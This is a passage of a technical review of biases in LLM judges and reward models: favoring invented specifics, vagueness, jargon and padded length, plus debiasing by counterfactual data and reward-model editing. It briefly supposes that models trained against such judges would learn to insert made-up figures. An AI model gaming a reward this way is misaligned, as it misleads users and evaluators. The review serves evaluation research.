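Zhou and colleagues targeted each bias directly. They used GPT-4o to write extra bad answers with subtle errors and a prominent feature, such as specific figures, and then to check that the good answer was still better. For judges that write out their reasoning, they began training with 100 worked examples per bias and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and a penalty for breaking the output format.

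Reward models need a different objective because they only produce scores. Write s⁺ for the score of the good answer, s⁻ for the score of the ordinary bad answer and s₁, …, sₙ for the scores of the extra bad answers. Training minimizes

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss is small only if the good answer scores well above all of the bad ones. A model that gives high scores to misleading figures will therefore have a large loss.

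The table compares Qwen2.5 7B before and after adding the extra bad answers to its training, which was otherwise unchanged. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Judge that writes | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias rate, all tested biases | 20.7 → 10.8 | 30.4 → 12.2 |
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 73.1 → 72.1 | 74.3 → 75.5 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 80.4 → 79.7 | 87.4 → 90.6 |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench | 53.4 → 49.7 | 62.3 → 58.3 |

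The bias rate fell by about half or more, but the JudgeBench score also fell by about four points. Zhou and colleagues don't give a separate result for concreteness, so the improvement on that bias is unknown. It could be below average, because human experts found the intended specifics in only 10 of 14 sampled training answers, the lowest share for any of the seven biases they checked. Adding more of this data can also make the judge worse. When it made up half of the writing judge's training pairs, the bias rate was 11.9 percent, slightly higher than with a smaller share, and accuracy on another benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7 to 53.2 percent.

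The trained judge may also have overcorrected. It chose the better answer in 77.4 percent of the rewritten pairs but only 72.1 percent of the originals, and an irrelevant feature shouldn't make the better answer easier to find. In the training data such features appear mostly in bad answers, so the judge could have learned to treat them as a sign of error. Gemini's filtering may also have raised the score by leaving rewritten pairs with clearer winners, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse on the rewritten pairs than on the originals.

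Park and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own data, which they say introduces a bias in the opposite direction. They recommend using it only alongside other preference data. A more direct safeguard would be to include pairs in which the better answer has the specific details.

### When specifics are a sensible cue

People who know a subject often give more specific answers than people who don't, so a judge that can't check facts may be making a reasonable guess when it favors specific answers.

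Suppose a share p of correct answers contain specifics, and a share q of wrong ones do. The judge sees one correct and one wrong answer, written independently, and only one of them has specifics. The odds that this is the correct one are

p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)].

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the odds are 2.25 to 1, so a judge that always picks the specific answer will be right 69 percent of the time. With no other evidence, that is much better than guessing. Specifics can also be valuable in themselves if the criterion is usefulness, because a real reference gives the reader something to look up.

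The argument holds only if p stays above q. If judges reward specifics, and developers use their verdicts to train or select models, wrong answers will contain more specifics, which raises q, because inventing a figure is easy. At q = 0.6, specifics no longer help identify the correct answer, and at q = 0.8 the specific answer is correct only 27 percent of the time. JudgeBiasBench is an extreme case because its rewriting always moves specifics toward the weaker answer. A high bias rate there shows that a judge relies on specifics, but not that this would hurt its accuracy on ordinary answers.

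The defense also fails when the judge has better evidence. A judge can tell that 0.110 isn't greater than 0.90 without looking anything up. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, judges made the fewest errors on mathematics before the rewrites, but the rewrites raised the average error rate most there, by 11.1 points. That average covers many biases, but judges could have protected themselves by working out the answers.

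A lack of knowledge does not explain all of the reliance on specifics either. The Llama Instruct reward model and Skywork-Reward-V2 were about equally accurate on the original concreteness pairs, at 82.0 and 81.2 percent, but specifics overturned 18.9 percent of the Llama model's correct verdicts and only 7.8 percent of Skywork's.

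## Vague and technical answers in preference models

Language-model judges can give an answer too much credit for specific figures and references, but also for broad statements with few specifics. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models and language-model judges overvalue five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They call an answer vague if it makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

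The study tests four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward models score each answer alone and receive no written criterion, and the judges are told only to pick the better response. Neither setup includes a criterion to which vagueness is irrelevant, so the study can't test criterion independence. Instead, it compares the models' choices with human choices on the same pairs. *Auditing the Judge* also argues for measuring judges' biases against human preferences.

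### Rewriting every answer twice

A language model that rewrites an answer to add technical terms may also fix typos or tidy the layout, and those changes could affect the score too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed that this happens. They had a language model reverse the sentiment of chatbot answers and then reverse it back. The scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, didn't return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have changed something else. Their solution is to compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. Write Re(y, 1) for answer y rewritten to add the feature, Re(y, 0) for y rewritten to remove it, and R for the reward. If y lacks the feature, its estimated effect is

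R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both answers now come from the rewriter, so side effects such as fixed typos appear in both and cancel out. This works if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their contribution to the reward doesn't depend on the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs this way, using GPT-4o. For vagueness, the first rewrite makes the answer sound comprehensive by briefly covering more aspects of the topic. The second makes it concrete again by going deeper into the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. The two answers therefore differ in breadth as well as specificity.

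Vague and specific answers can also differ in formatting. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a bulleted list with headings and the specific one is prose. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favor lists and bold text. If GPT-4o tends to add bullets when it broadens an answer and drop them when it deepens one, the formatting differences won't cancel out, and some of the apparent preference for vagueness will be a preference for lists.

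The jargon prompts have a similar weakness. One is a request for advanced terminology that suits a technical audience, and the other is a request for language that a non-expert can easily understand. Unlike the length prompts, neither includes the instruction to change nothing else.

### What the models and people chose

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. Three people compared the answers in each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority vote determined the human preference. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority chose the answer with the added feature. The human figure for vagueness and the disagreement rate for length are estimates from the paper's averages.

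| Added feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Models and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | about 61% | a third or less | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| List formatting | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Flattery | less often than people | more often than the models | 40.6% |

The result for lists shows why it matters to compare reward models with people, since both chose the structured answer nine times out of ten.

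The reward models chose the technical answer over the plain one in 47.5 percent of pairs, so they didn't prefer jargon overall, but they chose it much more often than people did. They were also bad at identifying the pairs in which people preferred it. A model that chose the technical answer in a random 47.5 percent of pairs would disagree with people about 49 percent of the time, and the reward models did no better. Always choosing the plain answer would have reduced the disagreement to 20.9 percent.

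People didn't agree on the exceptions either. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The jargon votes scored 77.3 percent, and random voting would score about 71 to 75 percent, depending on how often people called ties. So the overall difference between 47.5 and 20.9 percent is more reliable than the disagreement rate on individual pairs.

The right amount of jargon also depends on the reader. The questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and the raters were crowd workers, so specialists might have chosen differently. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields favored simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But replacing a term like "NP-hard" with a generic paraphrase made the text less precise.

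For vagueness, the human raters were three of the paper's authors, because the questions were about research on language processing and required expertise. Their agreement was higher, at 85.7 percent. But they knew the hypothesis and could easily have recognized a broad bulleted overview as the altered answer, so independent experts would have been a better check. The researchers chose scientific questions because these call for detail, so the result may not apply to questions where the user wants an overview.

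The three language-model judges also tended to favor the altered answers and to choose differently from humans. GPT-4o was a less independent judge than the others because it had written all the answers.

### Whether the training data explain it

All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to label jargon, vagueness and lists in 2,500 of these pairs. Jargon and lists were more common in the preferred answers, so a model could have learned to reward them.

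The training data explain the result for vagueness less well. The correlation between vagueness and preference was about the same in the training data as in the human choices on the test pairs, where people usually rejected the vague answer. The training data therefore seem to show no overall preference for vagueness that the models could have learned. But GPT-4o's labels may be unreliable because its prompt identified the preferred answer. It might have been more likely to label a rejected answer vague, which would hide a preference for vagueness in the data.

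People did not choose most of the preferred answers, although the paper describes them as "human-chosen". In the first release of the collection, ArmoRM chose the preferred answer in about 73 percent of the pairs, GPT-4 in 10 percent and people in 17 percent, according to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The GPT-4 pairs are those that Park, Jwa and colleagues designed to reduce concreteness bias and other biases. The four models used a later release, but if its makeup is similar, they may have inherited their tolerance of jargon from ArmoRM, which is also a reward model.

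Bharadwaj and colleagues also argue that training amplifies small imbalances in the data. Across the five features, the correlation between having the feature and winning averaged −0.12 for human choices on the test pairs and +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. For length, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. If exactly one answer in each pair has the feature, and that answer wins a share p of the time, the correlation should be 2p − 1. For length, the rates in the table give −0.33 for people and an average of +0.20 for the reward models. The published correlations must come from different choices or a different way of measuring length, so they are weak evidence of how much training amplifies a bias.

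A model can also learn to reward a feature that isn't more common in preferred answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* derives two ways preference training picks up irrelevant features: an average imbalance in the data, and a correlation between the irrelevant feature and something that does make answers better. For example, if answers that cover more topics tend to be both better and vaguer, a model may learn to reward vagueness as well as coverage. Counting how often preferred answers are vague wouldn't reveal this.

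Researchers could test the cause directly by training otherwise identical models on data with different amounts of jargon in the preferred answers. Comparing the four reward models can't replace that test, because they all learned from the same collection.

### Retraining on pairs where the feature loses

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs designed to weaken a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the targeted feature, either vagueness or jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add that feature, then trained the reward model to score the preferred answer above the rewritten one. They used 1,000 such pairs for vagueness. For jargon, they used 750, plus 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

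The table shows the changes after retraining on each feature separately, in percentage points.

| Feature | Models choosing the altered answer | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
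| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

Retraining clearly improved agreement with people only for vagueness and jargon. It lowered the rate at which the reward models chose jargon to about 22 percent, very close to the human rate. The models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so reducing those preferences moved the models away from human choices, though the increases in disagreement could be due to chance.

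Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The researchers also trained models on vagueness, jargon and length together, with 500 new pairs for each. These models chose the vague answer 38.5 percent of the time and the technical one just over 23 percent of the time, and their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 percent on average. The researchers call RewardBench a coarse measure of how useful a model is.

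GPT-4o did the rewriting for both the training and test pairs, using the same prompts to add each feature. A retrained model might therefore have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of making an answer vague, which would help less with vague answers from other sources.

Like the training pairs against concreteness bias, this retraining risks overcorrection, and the model could mark down a technical term that an expert needs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with length. Several newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for long answers, now penalize correct answers for being wordy.

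Newer work suggests that editing a reward model may be more effective than retraining it on rewritten pairs. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on five reward models. On RM-Bench-Hard, where style conflicts with quality, average accuracy rose from 52.5 percent to 54.5 percent with retraining and to 60.8 percent with editing.

The edit changes only the last step, in which the model multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a set of weights w to get the reward. The researchers find a direction C along which the representations vary with a feature such as length, and then reduce the part of w that lies along it:

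w′ = w − λ · [(w·C) / (C·C)] · C

Setting λ = 1 removes that part entirely. The researchers choose λ for each feature to change the scores as much as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount. Their features include length, formatting and confidence, but not vagueness or jargon, so it isn't known whether the edit would work as well for those.

### Breadth, depth and precision

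Some judges in the earlier experiments preferred more specific text. That is compatible with a preference for vague answers because a text can be detailed in more than one way.

Hu and colleagues replaced specific words in a summary with general ones but kept the same points. The vagueness rewrite also makes each point less specific, but it adds more points. An answer that covers eight topics in a sentence each can be as long and informative as one that explains a single topic in eight sentences. Which one a preference model scores higher depends on whether it rewards coverage or depth. A single scale from less to more detail would hide this difference.

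The number of technical terms in an answer is a poor measure of how much information it contains. In one of the study's examples, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis", which sounds more exact but tells most readers less. But "NP-hard" has an exact meaning that is difficult to express briefly in everyday words.

A vague answer can also sound certain. "Exercise supports health," for example, is hard to fault and contains no hedge. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that broad statements escape criticism in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. Admitting uncertainty is another way to avoid errors, but reward models penalize it. Fein and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

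To separate breadth from depth, an experimenter could write four prose answers to each question, covering one topic briefly, one topic in depth, several topics briefly, and several topics in depth. Comparing one topic in depth with several covered briefly, at equal length, would show which the model scores higher. Comparing answers that differ only in breadth or only in depth would show how each affects the score.

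## Padded answers and shortened answers

A judge that seems to reward detail may only be rewarding length. On image questions, Zou and colleagues found that most of the preference for informative answers remained when both answers were about equally long. For text, researchers have also changed the length while keeping the information the same. Most current judges can tell when a shortened answer has lost content. Whether they also reward padding depends on the judge, the kind of padding and, to a surprising extent, how researchers measure it.

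### Repeated lists and length-controlled scores

In an early test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3 percent), and GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7 percent).

In one example, the original answer explains transcription and translation in molecular biology, and the padded one explains each twice, with the repeats labelled "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased". GPT-3.5 still called the padded answer "more detailed and accurate", and Claude-v1 called it "fuller and more insightful". If these explanations reflect how the judges decided, both mistook repetition for detail.

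Length also affected scores on AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard that ranks models by how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers their answers to a baseline's on 805 instructions. The baseline answers also come from GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that a one-line prompt could change the scores. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 percent. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9 percent.

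To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model m wins) = σ(θₘ + φₘ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψₘ · γₓ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, θₘ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, and ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, with standard deviation s. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect. Setting ΔL to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

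With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 41.9 percent under the concise prompt and 51.6 percent under the detailed one. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction worked less well for some other models. For Claude 2.1, the gap between the two prompts shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points.

The regression doesn't separate padding from information. The prompt asked for detail, and if the answers became longer because they contained more information, setting ΔL to zero also removes credit for that information.

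### Length and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argued that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They assume that the quality of answer z to instruction x has two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. It is measured as conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer can't be predicted from the instruction. Entropy doesn't measure truth, so an invented figure can add information mass while lowering desirability.

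GPT-4 Turbo both wrote and judged the answers in separate tests of desirability and information mass. The first test varied desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Pasting an answer three times in a row triples its length but adds no information. These tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, whereas a judge that chose by length alone would have preferred them. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse than the originals.

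They then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, and compared the judge's choices with human ones. The last row of the table is for a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. All figures are percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Human choices | Judge | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
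| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

People also preferred the detailed answers, by almost as much as the judge did. Correcting for length moved the judge's scores further from the human ones, especially for concise answers. The correction does improve the match to Chatbot Arena, but Arena compares different models, whose answers may differ in length partly because of their default styles. When one model has to be concise, it probably leaves out content that readers want.

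As an alternative, Hu, Song and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length band. With this method, the judge's win rates were within about one point of the human ones, and the detailed answers' win rate fell to 55.4 percent. However, a longer reference usually contains more information, so matching on length partly matches on information. Lengths can also still differ greatly within the lowest band, which runs from 0 to 200 words.

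The method also shows how much of a training gain comes from length. Training the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on preference pairs lengthened its answers from 184 to 267 words on average and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. Against references of similar length, the gain was still 7.0 points.

### Expansions and truncations

*Judging the Judges*, by Sadman Kabir Soumik, separates a preference for length from recognition of completeness by comparing original answers with expanded versions, which should tie, and truncated versions, which should lose. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers, averaging 64 words, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. It then wrote expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to elaborate without adding new facts. The 25 truncations shortened complete answers from about 485 words to about 182, stopping at the end of a sentence.

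The test needs both padded and shortened answers. A judge that favors length and a judge that recognizes missing content would both choose a complete answer over a shortened one. They would differ on padded answers, where the first would choose the longer version and the second would call a tie or penalize the filler. But a judge that rejects padded answers may simply favor short ones, in which case it should also choose the shortened answers over the complete ones.

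The score for expansions, which runs from −1 to +1, is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge that always called a tie would score 0. The score for truncations is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer. The table shows three prompting strategies in the order baseline / step-by-step / combined.

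| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Chose the complete answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 / +0.46 / +0.56 | 88 / 100 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 / +0.40 / +0.32 | 100 / 100 / 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 / +0.32 / +0.36 | 100 / 96 / 96 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 / +0.26 / +0.28 | 96 / 92 / 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 / +0.06 / +0.14 | 100 / 96 / 100 |

Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025. The Claude model was the version dated May 14, 2025, but the names used for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models could refer to different versions over time.

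With the baseline prompt, all five judges nearly always chose the complete answer. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly favored the longer answer when it was supposed to contain no new facts. Their choices seem to depend on completeness and, separately, on length or elaboration.

The other scores are less certain because there are only 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless it called almost all the other pairs ties. GPT-4o's score amounts to a difference of two pairs. It is safer to say that neither judge showed a clear preference for length than that Claude prefers concise answers. Claude's perfect score on the truncations rules out a simple preference for short text.

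Soumik concludes that Llama and the Gemini models favor length regardless of content. The test doesn't quite show this, because elaboration, such as an extra step in a derivation or a plainer restatement of a definition, can help a reader without adding a fact. Human annotators checked some of the pairs that differ in formatting but none of the expansions, so we don't know how often people would call an expanded answer and its original a tie.

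In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be padded came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by which answer was actually longer, so the scores measure a preference for longer answers, whether or not they were the ones meant to be padded. An earlier version of the analysis confused an answer's length with its position. The paper's list of main claims still includes a preference for conciseness in all five judges, which the corrected scores contradict.

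Formatting is another possible confounder, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, lists and bold type to plain prose, but Claude had one of the strongest preferences for formatting (+0.68) and no preference for the longer answers.

The truncation test is fairly easy because an answer that ends after 40 percent of its content may look unfinished, and the complete answer always came first. A judge could do well on this test and still fail to notice that one important detail was missing from the middle of a paragraph.

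### Prompts that increased the preference

With the baseline prompt, the judge gives only a verdict and a reason. The step-by-step prompt makes the judge analyze both answers before choosing. The combined strategy adds a rubric, which includes completeness and depth of reasoning, and runs each comparison with the answers in both orders.

Neither strategy reliably reduced the preference for longer answers. Eight of the ten changes from the baseline in the table are increases, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with the combined strategy fell. Swapping the order of the answers without changing the prompt also had no consistent effect, and Soumik calls the problem open.

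The rubric's instruction to value completeness and depth may explain some of the increases. But the step-by-step prompt, which has no rubric, also raised GPT-4o's score, from −0.04 to +0.26. This prompt may make judges call fewer ties, so that a weak preference decides more verdicts. On MT-Bench, Claude's share of ties fell from 24 to 4 percent with this prompt, but GPT-4o's rose from 4 to 11 percent. Perhaps a judge that lists the merits of each answer finds more to list in the longer one, though nobody has tested this.

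The same strategies often improved agreement with human labels. On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude's agreement from 58.0 to 69.5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5 to 71.0, and Llama's from 65.0 to 69.5. It also made all three favor longer answers more strongly. An evaluator who chose a prompt by its agreement with humans could therefore make this bias worse without noticing.

Higher agreement on MT-Bench didn't carry over to every task. On LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks better, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 53.5 percent. The step-by-step prompt alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0 to 87.0 percent.

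### An audit that found almost no bias

By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, June 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. They defined this bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

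The audit includes all five of the judges that Soumik tested, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

| Judge | *Judging the Judges*: preference for the longer answer | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

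The two sets of numbers are on different scales, and the order of the judges isn't similar either. The differences in the last column mean little, since chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with this many comparisons.

The main difference is that Norman and colleagues didn't edit the answers, so length varied along with correctness, style and other qualities. A judge that rewards padding could still show no correlation with length if the longer answers in the data were often worse. Opposite biases could also cancel out, for example if the judge gave higher scores to long explanations and to short solutions to mathematics problems.

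*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote each one. It found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. This association doesn't show bias, because the longer answers may have contained more of what a patient or doctor needed.

Correlations this close to zero are surprising, even for unedited answers. Length partly predicts the labels of some benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues found that surface form alone predicts many of MT-Bench's human votes. The judges in the audit agreed with the human votes on 79 to 85 percent of pairs, excluding ties, so if people tended to vote for longer answers, the judges' verdicts should also correlate with length. Computing the same correlation for the human votes would show whether people did favor longer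 answers, but Norman and colleagues don't report it.

They caution that the result doesn't show verbosity bias is solved. It comes from one pairwise prompt and one way of measuring bias, and they turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that had it. Their recommendation to put less emphasis on verbosity bias when validating judges with standard pairwise prompts still goes further than the evidence supports.

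Comparing judges with people on the same answers avoids some of these problems. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that Llama 3.3 70B favored longer answers 9.9 points more than humans did and GPT-4o mini 11.3 points more, while Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini favored them about 2 points less. When human annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish, so an audit in one language may not apply to another.

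### Stronger judges and cruder padding

In July 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared judges of different strength on LLMBar, using the same generic, harmless text as padding throughout. Verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, to about 0.13 for the MiniMax M2 models.

The drop is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the score. If it is a flip rate, padding changed more than half of the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 54.7 percent. But the score could also be how often the judge chose the padded answer, with the padding always on the wrong one. In that case, padding had almost no effect on Qwen3-1.7B, which was only 46.3 percent accurate on LLMBar without padding and so already chose the wrong answer 53.7 percent of the time. The stronger judges' lower scores could then simply reflect their higher accuracy.

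The same paper reports that stronger judges have lower "granularity sensitivity", but it doesn't define the term or give any figures. The term may refer to how finely the rating scale is divided rather than how detailed an answer is, since its closest match in the discussion of earlier work is sensitivity to the rating format. The result therefore can't count as evidence about how judges respond to detailed text.

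Lukassen and colleagues provide clearer evidence of change because they gave old and new judges the same test. Their verbosity test changed 16 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2 more for GPT-4o, and between 0 and 3 more for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of the improvement had therefore come by GPT-4o, which fits the large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the repeated lists.

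A judge can resist crude padding and still favor elaboration. Generic text is unrelated to the question, and a repeated list is easy to spot once the judge looks for it. *BabelJudge* (2026) also uses crude padding, repeating sentences from the answer itself. The repetition adds no facts but makes the answer worse, so the judge should prefer the original rather than declare a tie. The expansions in *Judging the Judges* are harder to dismiss because they are fluent, relevant and newly worded, and may sometimes be useful.

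More capable judges aren't always less biased on the subtler tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored longer answers more than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did, although the difference is small for a sample of 50 pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, leaving out the three least valid judges raised the average length bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points. A judge whose verdicts are nearly random can't consistently prefer anything, including length.

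### Judges that penalize longer answers

Some newer judges have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context but the same final answer. They then tested whether reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The table shows accuracy in percent, before and after an edit that removes the length signal inside the reward model.

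| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |

DeBERTa, an older model, did well only when the correct solution was the wordy one. After the edit to remove the length signal, its accuracy was below 50 percent whether the correct solution was wordy or concise, so it had apparently been choosing by length and could hardly recognize a correct solution. The two newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. The edit restored most of the accuracy they had lost on wordy solutions without making them noticeably worse on concise ones.

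The typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested may have a similar problem. In the main verbosity test, only one of the eight models changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Three did when the better answer was the one edited, which is what we would expect if some of them mark answers down for being wordy.

A penalty for wordiness can also penalize detail. The rewritten mathematics solutions explain each step, which a student who is stuck might want, but AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a shorter solution with the wrong answer almost 44 percent of the time.

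## Scientific claims that lose their conditions

A judge can also make the opposite error and overlook a detail that the criterion does cover. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults under 40, and a summary says only that the drug lowers blood pressure. The age group is a detail, but without it the summary claims more than the trial showed, so a judge checking whether claims go beyond their evidence has to notice the omission.

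Language models often leave out such conditions when they write. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalized more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

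In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a claim starts to overreach. The seven judges changed their verdict after an average of only 32 percent of the edits that should have changed it.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Some of the edits leave the correct verdict unchanged, such as putting the clauses of a sentence in a different order. Others make a supported claim go beyond its evidence, so the verdict should change. If Tx is the text x after an edit T, and J is the judge's verdict, the two scores are

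S = P[J(Tx) = J(x)], over edits that preserve the correct verdict

R = P[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)], over edits that change the correct verdict

S is invariance, which measures criterion independence, and R is sensitivity. An ideal judge has S = 1 and R = 1.

A judge that calls every claim "supported" never changes its verdict, so it has S = 1 and R = 0. Norman and colleagues, who audited 21 judges for a correlation between verdicts and length, would find none in this one. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but each would score 0.5 if S and R were averaged, so Chen and colleagues report the two scores separately.

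If a judge changes its verdict with the same probability q after any edit, then S = 1 − q and R = q, so S + R = 1. A sum above 1 means the judge distinguishes relevant edits from irrelevant ones at least some of the time.

A judge can raise R and lower S just by changing its verdict more readily. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues had each one give a numerical grade, then chose each judge's cutoff so that S was at least 0.90.

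### Covering more and committing harder

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim can overreach, in scope and in strength. Their example starts with the 
claim that "the method may improve performance in this basin". Saying that it "improves performance in all basins" overreaches in scope because it covers more places. Saying that it "substantially and consistently improves performance" overreaches in strength because it makes a firmer claim about the effect.

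Both of these rewrites also drop "may", so they don't separate scope from strength. "The method may improve performance in all basins" would change only the scope, and "The method improves performance in this basin" would change only the strength. The experiment used single edits like these, four types for scope and three for strength.

One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and a third did the judging. Three human annotators decided whether each edit made the claim overreach. They read 478 pairs of sentences with the evidence, without knowing which sentence was edited, and chose the one that claimed more than the evidence supported, if either did. Any two annotators agreed on 85 percent of the pairs on average. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

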